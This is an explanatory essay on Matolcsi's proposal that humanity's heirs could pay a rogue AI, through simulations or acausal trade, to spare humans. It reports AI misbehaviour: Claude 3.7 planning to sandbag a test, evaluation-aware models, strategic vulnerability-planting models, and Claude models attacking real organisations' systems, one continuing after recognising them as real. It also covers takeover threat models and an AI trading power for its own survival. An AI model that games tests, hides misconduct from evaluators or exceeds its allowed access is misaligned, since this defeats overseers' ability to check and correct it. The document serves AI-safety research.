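Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who posted it in 2007 to SL4, an early forum about superintelligence. Nelson wanted to deter a rogue AI. If humans eventually built a friendly AI, it would simulate rogue ones and shut down those that harmed people. A real rogue AI couldn't be sure that it wasn't simulated, so it would have a reason not to harm people.

The blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) compares a scheme of this kind with a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr. Evil, safe in a fortress on the Moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he learns that philosophers on Earth have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. He can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, but says he is "not entirely comfortable" with that. The blogger suspects that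 Elga wouldn't really surrender.

The same blog calls the scheme a possible "last line of defense" and lists six ways it could fail. In four of them, the AI fails to properly consider that it might be simulated. For example, it might destroy the world before thinking of the possibility, or its makers might have built in an axiom that its world is real. The blogger considers these AIs irrational, because such AIs would on average achieve more of their goals if they allowed for being simulated. The other two failures don't involve this mistake. An AI using evidential decision theory might respond by making many simulated copies of itself, and another AI might care only about things outside any simulation, or refuse on principle to be manipulated.

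An AI might restrain itself because of simulators who may not exist. Bostrom named this general effect "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Message to Any Future AI* lists "Rolf Nelson's attack" among arguments meant to convince an AI that someone is testing its benevolence.

In the 2022 essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares (So8res) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the belief that agents with the right decision theory will be friendly to one another, including a suggestion on Twitter that a paperclip-making AI might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. Matolcsi accepts most of the essay's objections. Humans can't convince an AI that present-day computers are simulating it. They can't ask for half the universe and offer less than half in return, or reward the AI with resources it has just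 given them, and they shouldn't threaten it with torture. But Matolcsi disagrees with Soares's claim that there is no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans. An AI wondering who might simulate Earth on the brink of superintelligence would soon think of Earth's descendants, some of whom would want humans spared.

### What Matolcsi proposes

The simulators in Matolcsi's scheme are the descendants of a humanity that built a safe superintelligence and settled much of the universe. They run many simulations of societies about to build their own superintelligence. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over its world. If computers couldn't run good enough simulations, the simulators could let life evolve on real planets and watch it with tiny robots.

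When an unsafe AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They allow it to secure its position and stop anyone from building a rival. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm the humans and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. After that it can have the rest of the universe.

The AI has to bind itself before it becomes much cleverer, and before it tries to find out whether its world is real. As it spreads through space it will grow more confident that it is in base reality, because few simulators would bother to simulate so much. By then it can no longer go back on the deal. Updateless decision theory would recommend a similar policy, but an AI with a different theory could also adopt it while it was still unsure where it was. (Rewriting its own goals reliably may be difficult for a young AI. Matolcsi lets it take as long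 as it needs.)

The simulators pay with real planets, which the AI may use as it likes, subject to some rules against torturing sentient beings. This deals with one of the worries on the 2007 blog, since even an AI that cares only about the world outside has something to gain. Matolcsi gives his own prices as a guide:

| What the simulated AI does | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Leaves the humans alone | 10 planets, less a deduction in proportion to the number it killed while taking over |
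| Also makes improvements to Earth that its people don't really object to | 10 more planets |
| Kills many people but leaves some population alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone physically but runs their uploaded minds | 2 planets |
| Harms humans, or investigates whether it is simulated before binding itself | At best, a server to run on |

Matolcsi published the proposal mainly as evidence for an AI in our world, which shouldn't expect to meet him personally. If the AI reads that some humans sincerely intend to carry out the proposal, it can infer that people in more successful civilisations probably had the same idea.

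### When an AI should accept

Take an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and wants real ones, so that a simulated planet is worthless to it. Let s be its credence that it is in a simulation run by people who will pay, and b its credence that it is in base reality. Sparing the humans gains it ten planets in the first case and loses it one in the second. It should therefore spare them when

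10s > b.

If these are the only two possibilities, b is 1 − s, and s must exceed 1/11, or about 9.1%. The simpler rule used for Bostrom's simulators would put the threshold at 1/10, because the agent in that case gave something up whether or not it was simulated, whereas this AI gives up nothing it values if it is simulated.

The possibility of indifferent simulators makes the deal easier to accept. Suppose the AI is 50% confident that it is in a simulation whose makers don't care what it does. It can ignore that possibility, since nothing it does there matters to it, and the credence it needs in simulators who would reward it for accepting the deal falls to 1/22. It can't ignore simulators who would reward the opposite behaviour.

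Matolcsi can adjust the number of simulations to produce whatever credence he needs. Let w be the measure of histories in which humanity succeeds, let an AI take over in the remaining 1 − w, and let each successful civilisation run n simulations. An AI that counts the places where it might be will set s to b in the ratio wn to 1 − w. If humanity succeeds in only 1% of histories, ten simulations each are enough to give a credence of 9.2%, just over the threshold, and the successful civilisations pay out a hundred planets apiece. With a reward of R planets and a cost of c, the general condition is

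wnR > (1 − w)c.

Some AIs may want only to survive, or to finish some large but limited task. Matolcsi thinks humans could get much more from them. In his proposal, simulators would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, while keeping some protection for itself. They would give it a 50% chance of survival if it merely spared the humans, and at most 25% if it did neither. In base reality, an AI that kept power would almost certainly survive. But even if the AI thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is in a simulation, it should hand over power if it thinks the risk of its successor breaking the promise to protect it is below about 0.5%. Greenblatt objects that other simulators would also bid for an AI that is so easy to influence, until humanity no longer got a good deal. Matolcsi agrees that this part of the plan is less likely to work.

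### Payment without simulations

In the condition above, n and R appear only as a product. An AI that cares only about the total number of planets would value a hundred planets for one simulated AI as much as ten planets for each of ten. The successful civilisations may therefore not need to simulate anyone. They could predict which AIs in other histories spare their humans, and use some of their own planets for whatever those AIs want. If they use P planets in total, the AI should accept when wP > (1 − w)c. Matolcsi regards this as essentially the same proposal as the one with simulations. It is the deal between the paperclip-maker and the protector of sentient beings, with humanity's luckier counterparts as the protector.

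Like any acausal trade, this version can persuade only an evidential or updateless reasoner. A causal reasoner would spare the humans only if it thought it might be simulated.

Soares gives an example of why the number of simulations may matter little. Suppose that humanity survives in one history in a billion and simulates the AI a trillion times there. Going by the number of copies, the AI should be a thousand times more confident that it is simulated than that it is real. But if it cares how much of all reality becomes paperclips, it won't give up an entire universe for a reward in a billionth of reality. Soares first offered this as a refutation of Matolcsi, then withdrew it when Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi asks for only one planet. One planet in nearly every history is worth a billion planets in one history in a billion, and a civilisation that had settled much of the universe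 could give the AI that many.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, calls the simulations a distraction and thinks the post should have stopped at the trade. Matolcsi replies that his critics are too confident that the first AI to take over will be an ideal updateless maximiser. He says many humans seem to reason causally (Habryka denies this, citing how people respond to threats), and the AI might too. Giving the AI ten planets in each of a million simulations takes few more resources than giving it ten million planets once, and it might persuade an AI that considers its chance of being simulated. Predicting the AI accurately might require simulations anyway. The simulations are a sensible hedge, but if they alone can sway an AI, less friendly simulators can sway it too.

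### What delay costs

An AI that spares humans may lose more from delay than from giving up the Earth. The fastest way to begin settling the universe could be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would leave it uninhabitable, so sparing humans might mean starting later. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Expanding aliens could increase that loss. Matolcsi argues that the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would already have reached us, and he estimates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million.

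Greenblatt conservatively assumes that evolved life controls 1% of all measure and will spend a millionth of its resources on saving others from extermination. The offer is then worth one part in 100 million, the same share of its resources that the AI would give up by sparing humans. More exactly, let w be the share of measure that evolved life controls and β the share of its resources it spends. If sparing humans takes a share d of the AI's resources, the AI should accept when wβ > (1 − w)d. With these figures, the left side is 1.00 parts in 100 million and the right side is 0.99, so the AI should narrowly accept.

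Nobody chose the two estimates to match, and each is meant to be pessimistic. With Ord's figure for the loss, the offer is worth about fifty times what the AI gives up. But Matolcsi's upper bound may be too low. Suppose aliens 100 million light years away in every direction set out when our AI does, and everyone travels at close to the speed of light. They would meet our AI 50 million light years from us, and a year's delay would move that frontier half a light year closer. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the loss would be about 3 × 0.5 / 50,000,000, or three parts in 100 million. Greenblatt's offer would then make up for only a third of the loss.

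The survivors could offer more. Matolcsi imagines the universe divided equally among the people now alive. Eighty of them would own one part in 100 million, enough to compensate for a year's delay if successes and failures have equal measure. If humanity succeeds in only 1% of histories, it would take about 8,000 people, still a very small minority. He thinks that enough people care about their families' survival to raise one part in ten million. That is ten times the share that compensates for a year's delay, so the deal works if successful histories have more than 1/11 of the total measure. This is the same threshold as before, but it now applies to how often humanity succeeds instead of what an AI believes about its location.

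Habryka thinks lost galaxies are the wrong measure of what an AI would lose by sparing humans. While humans remain alive and the AI hasn't secured its position, somebody might build a rival, and every extra year on Earth leaves more time for something to go wrong. Greenblatt agrees that the loss would be much greater if AIs were competing with one another, or if the aim were to change how an AI takes over and not just what it does afterwards. Some AIs might also care less about the future the further away it is, which would make any delay a serious loss to them.

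Matolcsi largely concedes the point about the takeover itself. Being first to control the universe is worth so much to a paperclip-maker that a tiny improvement in its chances outweighs ten planets. He writes that the AI probably wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but might bomb the United States if that helped it win. So the deal protects, at most, those who are still alive once the AI faces little threat.

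### Seventy-five coin flips

Soares's main doubt is about w. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving need not believe that it survives in 20% of the histories that branch off from today. They may not know how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe, but still expect almost all of those histories to turn out the same way. Soares suggests that the survivors might be 75 even-odds quantum events away from us. Their measure would then be 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 3.8 × 10²², and even if they offered everything in their universe, the humans in the losing histories would barely get a single star in return.

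Matolcsi asks why the branching should start today, since a civilisation that split off from ours 200 years ago could have the same fears and make the same offer. Soares agrees that earlier branches have better odds, but says that the people with the strongest reason to care about us are those who parted from us recently. If we are doomed, almost all of them are too. Earlier branches include many more survivors, but those survivors also have many more doomed relatives to rescue and may prefer the ones closest to them.

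Matolcsi and Greenblatt think that Soares's career counts against a number as small as 2⁻⁷⁵. Suppose that his existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one part in ten billion. Whether he or a different sibling was born depended on tiny physical events about 35 years earlier, so a very few quantum events were enough to shift the odds by that much. An illness ten years ago that kept him from working for a week might have shifted them by one part in ten trillion. Both shifts are far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. They argue that if nothing that happens to one person could change the odds by more than 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares would do more good buying mosquito nets.

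Soares answered that he meant 2⁻⁷⁵ for the far end of a scale, where people can already hear the machines coming and hope that some version of themselves will survive, and not as an estimate for the present. He thinks that 75 well-chosen events 50 years ago would very likely have been enough to save us. His best guess is that 75 would not be enough today, though he says he hasn't thought about it in detail.

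The argument from his career is persuasive against the figure of 2⁻⁷⁵, but it doesn't show that survivors would have enough resources to make the deal. At a measure of one in ten billion, they could easily trade for a planet for every doomed Earth. They could not compensate for a year's delay that uses up one part in 100 million of a universe, because that would take a hundred times everything they owned. Even if they gave up their whole universe, they would need a measure of about one in 100 million, and nobody expects them to give up more than a tiny fraction of it.

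Matolcsi also suggests ways to make an AI doubt its own estimate of w. His simulators could create civilisations even less prepared than ours, so that an AI surrounded by incompetent humans would suspect that more competent ones were simulating it. They could make the simulated universes small, to suggest that the one outside is far richer. They could also tamper with the AI's reasoning so that it always concluded that humanity had almost no chance, though he has ethical doubts about this. Greenblatt thinks that such tricks matter only to an AI with a poor decision theory, because an updateless AI cares how much the survivors can actually give in return.

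### The insurance pool

Greenblatt would also have aliens give resources to AIs that spare their makers. He imagines three planets with equal measure, each with a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and each inhabited by a species that would give a thousandth of its future resources not to die out. The species agree that any of them that keeps control will give resources to the AIs on the other planets in return for sparing their makers. If the three outcomes are independent, a species dies out only if all three lose control, which has a probability of 1/8, so each species' chance of surviving rises from 50% to 87.5%.

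If all three planets succeed or fail together, the pool leaves the chance at 50%. Soares expects something close to this. He also doubts that capable civilisations would let us join. People don't share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour, though they may give him money as charity.

Greenblatt replies that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten. The situation resembles a counterfactual mugging based on the 20th digit of pi, where an updateless agent would pay even after looking up the digit. Soares compares an insurance contract that appeals only to people who haven't thought about their own competence to one that becomes void if anyone reads the small print. A capable civilisation would suspect a trick and would have better uses for the money, such as insuring the histories in which a few of its own rogues launched an AI too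 early, since it could work out precisely what that AI would want.

Greenblatt therefore suggests an insurance pool of all the civilisations that look about as competent as ours, in which no member knows that it is at lower risk than the others. Suppose each has an 85% chance of losing control. Even if the problem is very hard, he expects more than one in a thousand of them to succeed. If exactly one in a thousand did, each survivor would have to rescue 999 others. If each rescue takes one part in 100 million of the survivor's universe, the total is about one part in 100,000, well below the thousandth that the aliens in his example would give up. The total would stay within that thousandth unless survivors were rarer than about one in 100,000.

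So a good deal of correlation is tolerable as long as a few members survive when things go badly. Soares isn't confident that they would. Much of his pessimism is about worlds where a far wiser civilisation could cope but nothing resembling Earth comes close to coping. Faville is more hopeful. He points out that the civilisations' superintelligent successors would make the deal, and that they could know all about our history yet choose to disregard the facts that reveal whether such a history ends well. He estimates that if nothing requiring fewer resources saves humanity from a hostile AI, there is about a 30% chance that some kind of insurance trade substantially does.

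### Finding the right AI to pay

Survivors who are willing to trade also need to know whom to trade with. Soares compares their task with reconstructing a box of gas that was once compressed into a corner. It is easy to describe an arrangement of the particles that looks plausible now, but extremely hard to describe one that would run back into the corner if time were reversed. Similarly, survivors could imagine many plausible doomed civilisations, but almost all of them would have next to no measure. If N bits of uncertainty remain, only one part in 2ᴺ of what the survivors give reaches any given real AI. If 50 bits remain and there are survivors in only one history in a billion, they couldn't buy a star.

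Matolcsi answered with a story about two AIs. One makes paperclips in base reality, and the other makes corkscrews in a simulation. God tells them that they are the only AIs and that one of them is simulated, but not which one. Each gives up a planet in the hope of getting ten. The simulators have never heard of the paperclip-maker, but their offer still persuades it. Soares thought that the story depended on what God tells the AIs, and that without this information a real AI would consider it about 2ᴺ times less likely that simulators had picked out its exact circumstances than that physics had produced them.

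But the AI is just as ignorant as its simulators about which details are realistic. Matolcsi supposes that evolved life succeeds in half of all histories and then runs two simulations of histories in which it failed. That makes two simulated AIs for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should be two-thirds confident that it is simulated. If it then learns the strength of gravity on its planet and the name of its maker, its confidence should stay at two-thirds, because as far as it can tell, each detail is as surprising in a simulation as in reality.

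Soares conceded the point while the two were drafting the terms of a bet about it. He accepted that simulators needn't be more uncertain than physics in the relevant sense, because they could wait until some species in their own region of space was about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that one. He called his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect". However, he thinks this example makes the simulation unnecessary, since nearby aliens could contact the AI directly and offer it a star in exchange for its makers. He expects some buyers to be kind and others to want humans for reasons of their own, so our future would more often be strange than pleasant.

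A commenter called dxu doubted that Soares should have conceded, arguing that most of the worlds simulators consider plausible would contain flaws that real physics never produces. An ideal reasoner that was probably simulated should therefore expect to notice such a flaw, and if it noticed none, it should conclude that its world was real. The argument resembles Carlsmith's about his bookshelf. dxu admits that it assumes a reasoner able to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one. Soares agreed that this would make a mature superintelligence hard to fool, but thought it hardly mattered if nearby aliens could buy us anyway. The objection is also less of a problem for Matolcsi, whose AI must commit itself while it is still too young to tell whether it is simulated.

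The variety of things an AI might want presents a similar problem. The commenter quetzal_rainbow supposes that it takes 100 bits to specify the goals of an AI built on Earth. That allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible AIs, which quetzal_rainbow puts at about 10³³, and simulating each once would require 10³⁴ planets. In fact 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the total is about 1.3 × 10³¹ planets, still far more than anyone could own. quetzal_rainbow adds that 10²⁹ simulations would use up the universe and leave an AI with a credence of only 0.0001 that it was in one. With the arithmetic corrected, and successes and failures given equal measure, the credence is about 7%. That is just short of 1/11, so the AI would still refuse.

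Matolcsi replies that no civilisation has to trade with every kind of AI. Each can use a quantum device to pick one at random. An AI with a particular set of goals takes over in one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the failed histories and receives an offer in one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the successful ones. The two factors cancel, so the condition is the same as before. Greenblatt thinks that an updateless AI could accept the offer even if these other histories don't exist, if it gave them reasonable prior probabilities. If the survivors do run simulations, they don't need to guess what an AI wants, because they can give it planets and let it decide what to do with them.

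The random draw has to match the real frequencies of different kinds of AI fairly well. If survivors select paperclip-makers only a tenth as often as such AIs occur, the ten-planet reward is worth only one planet to a paperclip-maker, and the gain disappears when successes and failures have equal measure. Survivors would also have to refuse to trade with some AIs. Matolcsi wouldn't give ten planets to an AI that planned atrocities on them, though he would look for a substitute. For example, he might give an AI that loved fox-hunting thirty planets stocked with robot foxes.

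### What the trade can buy

Habryka thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from the trade even if it works. He describes it as a possible multiplier on humanity's success, which does nothing if humans never succeed. Survivors can use part of what they control to get things in histories where humans failed, but the trade doesn't increase humanity's share of the whole. He sees no reason for anyone to change their plans, since making AI safe is still the best way to have more to bargain with.

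He is right about the total, but the gain depends on how people value the outcomes. Suppose humanity succeeds in half of all histories. Without the trade, Earth is inhabited only in that half. With the trade, it is inhabited in nearly all histories, but humans own ten fewer planets in each history where they succeeded. A total utilitarian, who values each additional planet filled with happy lives as much as the last, loses by this trade, but someone who mainly wants their friends and their friends' children to live gains enormously. Matolcsi says that he is drawn to both views, and that the second makes him want the deal.

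The survivors may no longer feel that way. Soares suspects they would find more enjoyable uses for the resources. Wei Dai compares Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult might well keep such a vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Wei Dai answers that a hundred-millionth seems trivial to us because extra money soon stops being much use, whereas utilitarians of the far future might value every galaxy equally. But the scheme needs only a small minority of survivors who remember being afraid and are free to spend their own share as they wish.

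Matolcsi concludes that nobody should claim more than an 80% chance that an AI will kill literally everyone, at least without explaining where his argument fails. Habryka objects that telling the public an AI might leave them alone would mislead them, because humanity would still have lost control of its future, which he considers vastly worse than the deaths of a few billion people. Greenblatt prefers to say that a takeover would end human control of the future and would probably kill billions. That wording is compatible with both Matolcsi's and Habryka's views, since the trade might save many lives and still leave almost everything else to the AI.

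Benson-Tilsen asks why the survivors should deal with the killers at all. Friendly AIs could simulate many possible worlds, find humans who were about to die from any cause, and bring them out to live in the survivors' universe. The AI that killed them wouldn't have to believe or agree to anything, so the 1/11 threshold and the losses from delay would no longer matter. Soares also suspects that this would take fewer of the survivors' resources than a deal with a distant AI, and compares it to the hope of waking up in a rescue simulation after a car crash. The people on the original Earth would still die, and whether the scheme saves them depends on whether a copy's survival counts as their own. Matolcsi's offers suggest that he wouldn't be satisfied with it, since they include ten planets for humans left alive on Earth and only two for their uploaded minds.

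## How present AI systems act when they may be in a test

Matolcsi's bargain works only on an AI that would act differently because it might be in a simulation. No one has observed an AI weighing an offer from humanity's heirs, but AI developers face a smaller version of the same problem. They test new models in staged situations, and if a model notices the staging, they can't be sure it would act the same way outside the test. Unlike the distant heirs, though, these testers are alive now, a model may have read about them in its training data, and they can retrain it or decline to release it. Good behaviour in front of them is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would treat simulators whose existence it could only guess at.

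### Tests that an AI can't recognise

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer who wants an AI to perform a task but doesn't know whether the AI is aligned (wants what the developer wants) or misaligned. Each time the AI faces the task, it takes either a good action or a bad one. The developer runs N tests and then decides whether to deploy the AI. The tests look exactly like the real task, and the AI doesn't remember earlier episodes, so it has to take the good action with the same probability p every time.

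A misaligned AI in this model cares only about what happens in deployment. There it gets R for the bad action and −1 for the good one, and it gets nothing if it stays on the shelf. It would therefore rather never leave the laboratory than leave it and behave well, which Chen and colleagues intend as a worst case. If the developer deploys only an AI that passes every test, the misaligned AI's expected payoff is

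pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p].

An AI that always misbehaves never gets out, and one that always behaves gets out only to do what it dislikes. Its best choice lies in between:

p = NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1)).

With R = 1 and a single test, the misaligned AI behaves well with probability p = 1/4. It therefore fails the test three times in four, and if it passes, it still has a one-in-four chance of behaving well in deployment. With ten tests, p rises to 5/11, but the AI has only about a 1 in 2,700 chance of passing all ten. Testing thus catches misaligned AIs, which Chen and colleagues call screening, and restrains those it misses, which they call disciplining.

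Which effect the developer should rely on depends on the stakes. Let the good action be worth G to the developer and the bad one −1. The developer then breaks even on deploying an AI that behaves well with probability 1/(G + 1), while a misaligned AI won't accept deployment if it has to behave well more often than R/(R + 1). When R ≤ 1/G, no rate of good behaviour benefits both sides, and the developer can only hope to screen misaligned AIs out. When R is larger, some rates benefit both. With R = 3 and G = 1, a misaligned AI will behave well up to 75% of the time, and the developer gains from any rate above 50%. A developer with many tests could promise to deploy any AI that behaved well in slightly under 75% of them, and would gain even from the misaligned ones.

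But the developer must keep that promise. If it were free to reconsider and always found a misaligned AI worth deploying, it would deploy the AI whatever the test results, and the AI would have no reason to behave. Chen and colleagues find that a developer that cannot commit can do no better than deploying only aligned AIs.

They also consider a milder case, in which the AI would rather behave well in deployment than not be deployed. This is closer to Matolcsi's proposal, where an AI that spares the humans keeps nearly everything else. The value to the AI of behaving well, L, is now positive. If the AI must pass every test, it always behaves well once N + 1 is at least R/L. One test is enough if good behaviour gets the AI 99% of what it could have had, and nine are enough if it gets only a tenth.

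This looks very encouraging for Matolcsi, but the developer in the model can keep an AI from the real task until it passes the tests, so an AI that misbehaves risks its only chance of acting in the world. Humanity's heirs lack this power, because an AI taking over base reality is already acting in the world and no simulator can return it to testing. The heirs have to make up for this by rewarding the AI's simulated counterparts, which is where the 1/11 threshold comes from.

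Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, apply the same reasoning to a coding assistant that goes through 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. An AI that wrote insecure code at a fixed rate of 1% would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through the tests. A strategic AI chooses its own rate. If it gains from every piece of insecure code in deployment and is indifferent between writing secure code and staying on the shelf, its best rate is about one in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing and plants ten vulnerabilities on average if it does. Extra tests barely change the 37%, because the AI responds by misbehaving less often, but 10,000 tests would cut the expected damage to one vulnerability. (In the harsher model, extra tests do catch nearly every misaligned AI, because there is a limit to how well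 it is willing to behave.)

All of this requires an AI that can't tell whether it is in a test or deployed. An AI that can tell will comply in every test and do as it likes afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an AI that only occasionally finds proof of which situation it is in. If such proof is common enough in deployment, the AI can do best by behaving perfectly until it finds some, in which case no number of tests will expose it. Chen and colleagues show that screening can still work when a lot of information leaks, provided that every clue the AI might see in deployment also appears in some tests. Matolcsi's simulators can't meet this condition for long, so he needs the AI to commit itself early on.

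The AI's decision theory also matters. Chen and colleagues assume that it follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, as an updateless agent would. They note that causal and evidential reasoners can arrive at the same policy if each has a suitable way of forming self-locating credences. But a causal reasoner can also get stuck with a worse policy. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for a forgetful causal reasoner as a policy it can't improve by changing one action and keeping the rest the same. With R = 1 and two tests, the best policy is to behave well one time in three. Always misbehaving is also an equilibrium, because an AI that expects to fail the other test gains nothing by passing this one. That AI is never deployed and gets a payoff of zero, so by its own standards it does as badly as the causal copies in the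 prisoner's dilemma.

Even an AI with the right theory might not find the best policy. Tewolde and colleagues built 61 decision problems involving forgetfulness, some of them about testing agents in simulation, and a popular commercial solver failed on all but the tiny ones. A young AI deciding how to treat humans would face a far less well-defined problem, with no agreed list of the tests it might be in.

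### What models do when they suspect a test

AI models sometimes change their behavior when they suspect a test. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 model during a biology test. The model's instructions implied that a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned to stay under 50% by giving some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of whether it would cheat, and submitted the correct answers instead.

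A larger 2025 study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, put models in fictional situations and looked for harmful conduct. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. Matolcsi's argument requires a difference in this direction, but the finding is only a correlation. Something else about a run might have made Claude both more likely to call the scenario real and more likely to misbehave.

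An experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026) gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. The paper studies language models whose own values bias their answers without their saying so. In one task, which involves a donation, the researchers compared the models' usual answers with the answers they gave when told at the start of every prompt that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test their behaviour. When told this, the models mentioned being tested more often and showed much less bias. The researchers conclude that hidden suspicion of a test probably hadn't caused the original bias, because a model that already suspected a test should not have reacted to the announcement.

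Telling a model that it is in a test can improve its conduct, but this tells the model both that the situation is artificial and that somebody is checking. The simulation argument depends on the AI believing that somebody is checking, because an AI that thinks its world is artificial but doubts that anyone will look at what it does there has no reason to hope for a reward.

It is also getting harder to find a model that doesn't suspect it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six open-weight models (ones whose numerical parameters anyone can download) from four families. All six represent evaluation and deployment differently in at least some of their layers. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often said it was being tested.

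Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. The company normally reports how its models behave in three kinds of extreme scenario, which tempt them to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. It withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model showed clear signs of recognising all three as tests, according to a passage of the system card (the safety report published with a new model) quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic suspected that the model had also recognised them in runs where it didn't say so. In a later audit, Anthropic picked its main case studies from runs in which the model didn't mention being evaluated, but conceded that this falls far short of ruling out unspoken awareness.

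A system can also behave differently in tests without having any beliefs about them. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to get rid of fast replicators, so they measured replication rates in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else, without working out that they were in a test or what the researchers would do to them.

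Training might do something similar to a language model. If developers reward good behaviour in situations that look like exercises, the model may learn to behave well in any such situation, without considering who set it up or what they might offer. This habit would resemble the restraint that Matolcsi hopes for, but it would be unlikely to last through a takeover, because a takeover would be unlike anything in the model's training. The studies above don't distinguish this habit from a real calculation about overseers. They also don't measure how confident a model is that it is simulated, so nobody can compare that confidence with 1/11.

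### Models that took real systems for simulated ones

If an AI thinks that the people around it aren't real, it may stop avoiding harm to them. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs for similar incidents and found six runs in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

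Three models were doing an exercise that asked them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the models could reach the real internet, because Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the environment had misunderstood each other. The models reacted differently as they saw more signs that the environment was real.

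Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then reasoned away this concern. It didn't recognise some genuine security certificates, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged the scene. When real machines began to run the software, it took them for scripted actors.

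The third model, an internal Anthropic research model, assumed for most of its run that the computers it reached were simulated and that its actions were therefore harmless. It later noticed that a system it had broken into was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

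Anthropic warns that the three original incidents were not a controlled comparison, and says it saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reading suits Anthropic, and it fits two of the models better than the third. The false belief largely explains what Mythos 5 and the research model did, but it can't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company involved was real. An argument meant to influence an AI through its beliefs about where it is would have had little effect on Opus 4.7 in those runs.

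Mythos 5's mistake is also relevant to dxu's argument that an ideal reasoner could recognize a simulation by its flaws. Mythos 5 was in the real world but still found what it took to be flaws. A model's training data stop at some date, so the present can look wrong to it because it is new. This supports Matolcsi in one way, because it suggests that a young AI might take seriously the idea that it is simulated even when it isn't, but Mythos 5 became less careful as a result.

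A small change to the rule for simulated agents shows when suspicion helps and when it hurts. Keep c for the cost of decency and s for the credence in being simulated. Let h be how much the AI minds harming real people, and v the reward it expects from a simulator for refraining. It refrains when

(1 − s)h + sv > c.

An AI with no scruples has h = 0, and the rule reduces to the earlier one, where raising s makes mercy more attractive whenever v is positive. If an AI does have scruples, with h = 5 and c = 1, and expects nothing from simulators, it refrains only while it is less than 80% confident that it is simulated. Raising s makes such an AI more careful only if what it expects from simulators, v, is greater than the weight of its own scruples, h.

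In Anthropic's exercises, v was probably negative. The people who set the task had asked for an attack, so a model that believed it was in their simulation had good reason to think they wanted one. Similarly, in the biology test, Claude 3.7 gave honest answers once it guessed that its testers were looking for honesty. If models that suspect a test mostly do what they think the testers want, persuading an AI that it may be simulated protects humans only if the AI also believes that its simulators want humans protected.

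## Rival simulators, threats and tiny probabilities

An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation still has to guess what the simulators want. Matolcsi hopes they want humans spared, but some might want humans killed, and others might have no interest in humans. Animals' gods raise the same problem. Crows raid the nests of smaller birds, so a robin's god might reward us for culling crows, while a Corvid-god would reward us for protecting them.

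Blaise Pascal's wager has a similar weakness. Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that anyone unsure whether God exists should try to believe, because a believer gives up little and may gain infinite happiness. The many-gods objection is that other gods are possible, and some might punish Christians or reward honest doubt. If every god offers an infinite reward, the wager gives no way to choose between them.

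Simulators would have finite resources, so an agent can at least compare their offers. Let p₊ be the chance that the agent is in a simulation whose makers reward mercy, and R₊ the reward. Let p₋ and R₋ be the same quantities for simulators who reward harm. The net incentive to be merciful is

p₊R₊ − p₋R₋.

This is zero if both kinds of simulator are equally likely and equally generous, even for an agent that is certain it is simulated. For gods who can only predict us from another history, the measure of that history and the chance that our behavior affects the reward replace p.

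Suppose that both kinds of simulator pay ten planets, and that sparing humans costs the AI one planet if it is in base reality. It should then spare them when

10(p₊ − p₋) > 1 − p₊ − p₋,

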